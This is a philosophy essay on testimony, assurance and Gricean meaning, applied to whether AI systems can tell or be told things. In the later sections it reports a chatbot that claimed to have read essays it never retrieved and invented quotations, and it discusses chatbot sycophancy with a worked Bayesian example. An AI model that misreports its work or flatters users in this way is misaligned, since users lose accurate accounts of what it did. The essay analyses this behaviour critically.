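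Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran’s The Exchange of Words*, uses a beer to illustrate the contrast. If a friend gets up from the couch and walks to the fridge, obviously wanting another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If he tells you there is, he has also made himself answerable for your belief. Boyer (2019), in *La parole donnée*, another review of Moran's book, recalls the film *Blow-Up*, in which a photographer enlarges a picture and finds he accidentally photographed a murder. The enlargement could prove in court, without anyone's word, that a man died in the park. If a witness had drawn the scene instead, the court would have to decide whether to believe the witness.

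Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, asks what we would lose if we could read each other's beliefs directly, like the souls in heaven that Plotinus imagined, who know one another's thoughts and have no need of speech. If words were only evidence of what people believe, this would be ideal. But people can be unaware of their own beliefs, and an observer who detects such a belief has to judge alone what it is worth. A speaker who tells us something has accepted that we may ask her what she means and how she knows.

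Moran also discusses apologies. We may want a man to say he is sorry even when his face and behaviour show it beyond doubt. The example shows that words can do more than reveal a state of mind, but it helps less with the question of belief, because the person who wants the apology already knows that he is sorry.

Moran also argues that if we treat words as evidence, we should distrust them. A detective who finds a footprint will trust it less after learning that someone left it to influence him. Speakers always mean to influence their hearers, so if their words were evidence, they should be as suspect as the footprint. Graham replies that whether deliberately produced evidence is suspect depends on who left it and why. A theist might believe that God deliberately produced all the evidence for the laws of nature so that people could read his thoughts, and she would have no reason to call it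 fraudulent. The table of hunters supports this reply. Everyone in it who points does so deliberately, but the gesture is good evidence of prey only when it comes from the informed friend.

### Assurance as a reason to expect the truth

Graham's reconstruction of Moran's view also suggests how a reductionist could account for assurance. In Graham's example, Sang-Hee tells a listener that a store closes early tonight. By assuring him of this, she gives him a right to complain if she is wrong or can't support what she said. He can reason that she would not have risked that complaint unless she had good grounds.

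This inference fits easily into Bayes' rule, because responsibility makes Sang-Hee less likely to state a closing time she hasn't checked. Suppose there is an even chance that she has checked it. If she has, she would tell him with probability 0.8. If she hasn't, she would still tell him with probability 0.4 when nobody will hold her to it, but only 0.1 when she will have to answer for a mistake. Her words then raise the probability that she has checked from 50 to 67 per cent in the first case, and to 89 per cent in the second.

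Someone who overhears her can make the same calculation. Graham compares this to driving on a highway, where all drivers can expect others to keep roughly to the speed limit, although only the police can enforce it. Some philosophers, including Edward Hinchman and Benjamin McMyler, think telling gives a special reason only to the person addressed. On Graham's reading, Moran disagrees and thinks the overhearer gets the same reason but not the right to complain.

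If the store is open late after all, the listener and the overhearer have made the same mistake on the same grounds, but Sang-Hee owes an explanation only to the listener. Their probabilities cannot explain this difference, because both had the same ones. The reductive account therefore covers how an assurance should change a belief, but it leaves out the relationship that the assurance creates between speaker and listener.

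Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), would reject even the first half of this. On Hinchman's account, the speaker intends to entitle her hearer to believe her merely because he understands what she is doing, not because he has evidence that she is right. But a hearer can understand a liar as well as he understands an honest speaker. Hinchman could answer that the entitlement lasts only until there is reason for doubt. That may describe how friends normally treat each other, but an agent that deals with strangers still has to decide how much doubt to start with. *Understanding that We're Getting Told* proposes a compromise in which telling is not giving evidence, but hearers use evidence to interpret it.

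It is also unclear how many signals carry assurance. Graham points out that young children tell us where their toys are, though they rarely if ever take on responsibility in Moran's sense. He adds that a speaker can hedge an assertion but not an assurance. *Testimonial knowledge*, an overview of the field, notes that philosophers usually count nodding and pointing as testimony. Yet the older hunter might fairly say that he only wanted his companion to look at the branch and did not promise him any prey.

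### Recognition as a reason

Grice required that recognising the speaker's intention be a reason for the hearer's response and not merely a cause of it. But the fact that someone wants you to believe something is not by itself a reason to believe it. You can recognise that a car salesman wants you to believe the car is sound without becoming any more confident that it is. The hearer needs a further premise. For the reductionist, this premise is that the speaker would not want the hearer to believe the claim unless it were true, while for Moran it is that the speaker has taken responsibility for the claim's truth.

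A calculation can use recognition as a reason in at least one important sense, because its result depends on whether the further premise holds. If the younger hunter learns that his companion was only guessing, his belief should fall back to 0.23. Whether Grice's blusher should blush does not depend on whether the man who grunts is honest or knowledgeable. A robot trained to expect prey whenever an arm goes up would be more like the blusher, even if it was usually right.

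The belief must also rest on what the speaker conveyed. Graham imagines saying "I'm Scottish" in a strong Scottish accent. If the accent alone convinces you, you have reached the belief he wanted, but not by believing him. A machine could pass many tests of communication in the same way, by using a feature of the message that happens to correlate with the right answer.

### What a model of assurance would need

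Suppose two hunters both give prey a probability of 0.84. One has kept a tally of his companion's gestures, and the other's companion has told him that prey is near. Their beliefs match, but only the second can demand an explanation if there is no prey. A model of the second hunter would therefore need a record of commitments, listing who vouched for what and to whom. The record should include only what the speaker asserted, not everything the hearer inferred from her choice of words. It would also have to change if she took back her statement, although her having made it would still be evidence.

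The model would also need a way to refuse trust. *Telling as Joint Action* (Lawlor, 2019) treats telling as a proposal that the hearer can accept or decline. In one example, Ingrid stands on a soapbox and tells Augie that he is one of the saved. He recognises what she is doing and hurries away. Lawlor thinks that Ingrid has given him no testimonial reason, because he has reasonably refused to take part. A Bayesian agent can't decline an observation. It can give Ingrid's words nearly the same likelihood whether or not Augie is saved, so they hardly change its belief. This produces the right belief but does not distinguish refusing to listen from listening and remaining unconvinced.

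Programmers could easily store commitments and refusals, but making them matter is harder. In the Wumpus games, the guide and the hunter share a score, so a guide who misleads her partner lowers her own score too, and blaming her would add nothing. Commitments would make a difference in a longer game between agents with partly different interests, where an agent that broke its word could lose future cooperation. The models of pointing and showing described so far have no such feature.

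### Machines as receivers

When a program calculates that its partner probably wants the red square, it may have recognised an intention, or it may only have produced a number that its programmers call an intention. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, approaches the question through functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it a mental state of a certain type. Fear, for example, is a state that is normally caused by signs of imminent danger and normally leads to avoidance. By this standard, a machine recognises a communicative intention if communicative behaviour causes a state in it that guides its expectations and actions in the right way.

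Bonard proposes testing this by experiment. Researchers would first list the mental abilities that human communication requires, such as sharing common ground and inferring what words leave unsaid. They would then find or design behavioural tests for each ability and give them to the machine. Human-level results would be evidence that people and the machine can communicate, which for Bonard means recognising each other's openly displayed intentions.

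An alternative is to inspect the algorithm. This works for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that posed as a psychotherapist. Its 200 lines of code show that it looked for keywords such as "mother" and returned stock replies. Inspection is much less conclusive for a neural network. The philosopher David Chalmers remarked in 2020 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. Bonard answers that a network could develop intermediate goals during training, including inferring what a writer intends, if this helped it predict the text. Bonard claims only that the training objective cannot rule this out, not that it happened. Bonard's method also allows looking inside the network for representations of what a writer intends, and Kwon's probes of the birdhouse messages are one way to do so.

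A well-known weakness of behavioural tests is that a system can pass them without having the ability they are meant to detect. An image classifier that seems to recognise cows may fail when the cow isn't standing on grass. BERT, an early Google language model, reached human-like scores on a standard language test but did badly when researchers changed the wording, because it had relied on telltale keywords. Careful experimenters can remove the shortcuts they know about, but a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block shows that this isn't enough. Block's robot contains an enormous table listing how a particular person would respond to anything she might hear. It converses exactly as she would, but Block denies that it is intelligent.

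Bonard replies that tests can also examine the steps between hearing and answering. The hunter in Jiang and colleagues' model would do fairly well on such a test. It is programmed to reason about what the guide knows and expects, and its interpretation changes sensibly when either of these changes. On a functional view, this is good evidence of a limited ability to recognise what someone is trying to achieve.

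There is also evidence against crediting it with more. The simulated hunter can't consider that a raised arm might be a stretch, and it can't represent a guide who wants it to believe something false, because it assumes that she is trying to help. A receiver would have a better claim to recognising an intention if it could conclude "she wants me to think that prey is near" and still give prey being near a probability of 0.02, because it would be keeping what the signaler wants it to believe separate from what it believes. An assistant that tells its user about a planted instruction without obeying it shows some of this ability.

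Other philosophers demand more than the right causal role. According to Bonard, François Recanati holds that a hearer must be conscious of what the speaker has said. A machine can be conscious in the sense that the information is available to it for reasoning, action and report, and researchers can test for this. But if Recanati's requirement is that understanding must feel like something, behavioural tests may never show whether a machine meets it. Bonard thinks that most theories of communication need only the first kind of consciousness, though there may be exceptions, such as consoling a grieving friend, who may want someone who can feel what he feels.

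Moran's requirement is social. In a passage that Lawlor quotes, he says that both parties must "know together" what they are doing for an assertion or promise to take place. Lawlor's counterexample is a dying woman who confesses a crime to someone she can barely perceive. Her listener understands her, but she can't tell that he does, so they don't know together what they are doing. It still seems natural to say that she has given him a reason to believe her. If so, a machine would not need to complete every part of the exchange to learn from being told something.

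A machine may also have no right to complain when someone misleads it, but it can still learn from assurances. On Graham's account, an overhearer lacks that right too, yet gets the same reason to believe as the person addressed. For example, a company can complain if a customer gives its assistant a false address, and that right gives the assistant a reason to expect a true one.

### Machines as partners

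The same doubts arise when the machine sends the message instead of receiving it. If it intends nothing, its words may be like a thermometer reading, which we can learn from although the thermometer doesn't tell us anything in Grice's sense. Moran considers a human case in which electrical stimulation of the brain makes someone utter a sentence. We might learn something from the sentence, but not by relying on her understanding of the words or on any wish to give us a reason.

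Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the sceptical case before giving their own view. Developers train a chatbot with a reward model that scores text, and nothing guarantees that the reward model will consistently favour texts that express any particular proposition. On one influential account, an agent that forms an intention also commits itself to an outcome and stops considering incompatible options, but it is not clear that a chatbot does this. Its rewards reflect the average preferences of the people who rated outputs, not the beliefs of the current user. Grice's definition also requires the speaker to want the change in belief to come about through recognition of her intention.

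In their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues argued that people who find meaning in a language model's output are under an illusion, because readers interpret any fluent text as though someone meant something by it. Bonard's point about intermediate goals is the best reply to the claim about intentions. Rewarding a model for its text can lead it to develop goals about readers if pursuing them brings more reward, just as an animal with simple rewards can learn elaborate plans. This shows that chatbots could have such goals, but not that any particular chatbot does.

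Stone and Stojnić reply to a different part of the argument. They accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that sentences need them to mean something. In one of their examples, a doctor texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child, and the nurse gives a patient a test at four. The doctor didn't intend to give that instruction, but it would be bizarre to say that the nurse only imagined that the sentence meant anything. Similarly, a quiz contestant who means to say "cats" but says "rats belong to the family felidae" has said something false rather than meaningless.

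Stone and Stojnić hold that an output contains a word if the process that produced it selected an item whose history goes back through other people's uses to the word's origin. Waves that happened to trace "Spain" in the sand would not have written a word, because nothing in the process connects the marks to that history. A language model's training text does connect its output to that history. Stone and Stojnić compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs are real chess moves even though it does not intend to follow the rules.

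They also argue that critics of chatbots need this kind of meaning, because calling a chatbot's statement false requires accepting that it meant something. In 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. It praised essays it had not retrieved, assured her that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written.

This defence of sentence meaning is convincing, but a sceptic can accept it and still deny that anyone told Guinzburg anything. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether a chatbot itself means what it outputs, so their account allows for a sentence that has an ordinary meaning but no signaler. The same would be true of Grice's bus bell if a faulty timer rang it three times. The passengers would know what three rings mean, but the conductor would not have told them that the bus was full.

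Stone and Stojnić extend their view to gestures, arguing that conventions determine how pointing fixes what a word like "that" refers to. Even if they are right, the conventions would only let the younger hunter identify which branch his companion meant, and he would still have to work out why it mattered.

At the opposite extreme from Bender and colleagues, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend what they call the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. They argue that attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots helps people make sense of them so reliably that philosophers should be slow to call it a mistake. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system.

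A functional view could be part of the explanation, and machines would satisfy it to different degrees. The guide in the Wumpus game chooses signals by calculating how they will change the hunter's belief, so the objection that its reward concerns only text does not apply. But like the RSA speaker, it doesn't intend its partner to recognise this aim. When Gemini 3 Pro played the cat-and-dog game, it reasoned in writing about the choice of a light code that its partner would have to interpret, which is some evidence of an aim to communicate. Stone and Stojnić would be cautious about this evidence, because they think added reasoning steps only make it harder to see what drives a model's choices. An experimenter could test for such an aim by telling the model that its partner can't see the light. If the model was using the light to inform its partner, it should then stop paying attention to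 the code.

### Interpreting another artificial agent

An agent that receives a message from another machine can update its beliefs without settling this debate, because Bayes' rule requires only an estimate of how likely the message would be in each state of the world. The agent can reasonably start with the ordinary meaning of the words to work out what the message is about, and use the other system's record to estimate how often such messages are true.

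The receiver does need to know something about how the message was produced. Stone and Stojnić imagine the same conversation produced by hidden human workers, by a program that stitches together retrieved passages, and by a neural network. They would give the sentences the same meaning in all three cases. But someone deciding what to believe should distinguish the three sources, because they may differ in how likely they are to produce a given sentence when it is true and when it is false.

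Suppose one software agent reports to another that "some tests passed", and the receiver starts with equal probabilities that all passed and that only some did. If the sender chooses its words like an RSA speaker with α = 1, the receiver should raise the probability of "not all" to 75 per cent. If the sender picks at random between "some" and "all" when both are true, the figure is 67 per cent. If the sender uses a template that prints "some tests passed" whenever at least one did, the figure stays at 50 per cent. The sentence means the same in each case, but the receiver can infer something from the absence of "all" only if the sender might have used it.

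A sender can also take the receiver's beliefs into account without trying to inform the receiver. Stone and Stojnić discuss sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Suppose an agent is 70 per cent sure of a plan and asks another agent to confirm it. If the second agent approves 95 per cent of good plans and 10 per cent of bad ones, its approval should raise the first agent's confidence to about 96 per cent. If sycophancy leads it to approve 60 per cent of bad plans, its approval should raise that confidence to only about 79 per cent. The first agent would probably learn more by asking an open question that doesn't reveal its own view.

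Assurance is harder to transfer to machines. Sang-Hee's listener could trust her more because she would have to answer for a mistake, but a software agent may lose nothing by being wrong. A company that accepts liability for its agent has a reason to make the agent reliable, even though nobody there chose the particular sentence. Other agents can factor this into their likelihoods if they know which company is responsible. The company's liability is more like a guarantee on a thermometer than a witness's word, because it covers the system in general and the company has not considered whether this particular statement is true.
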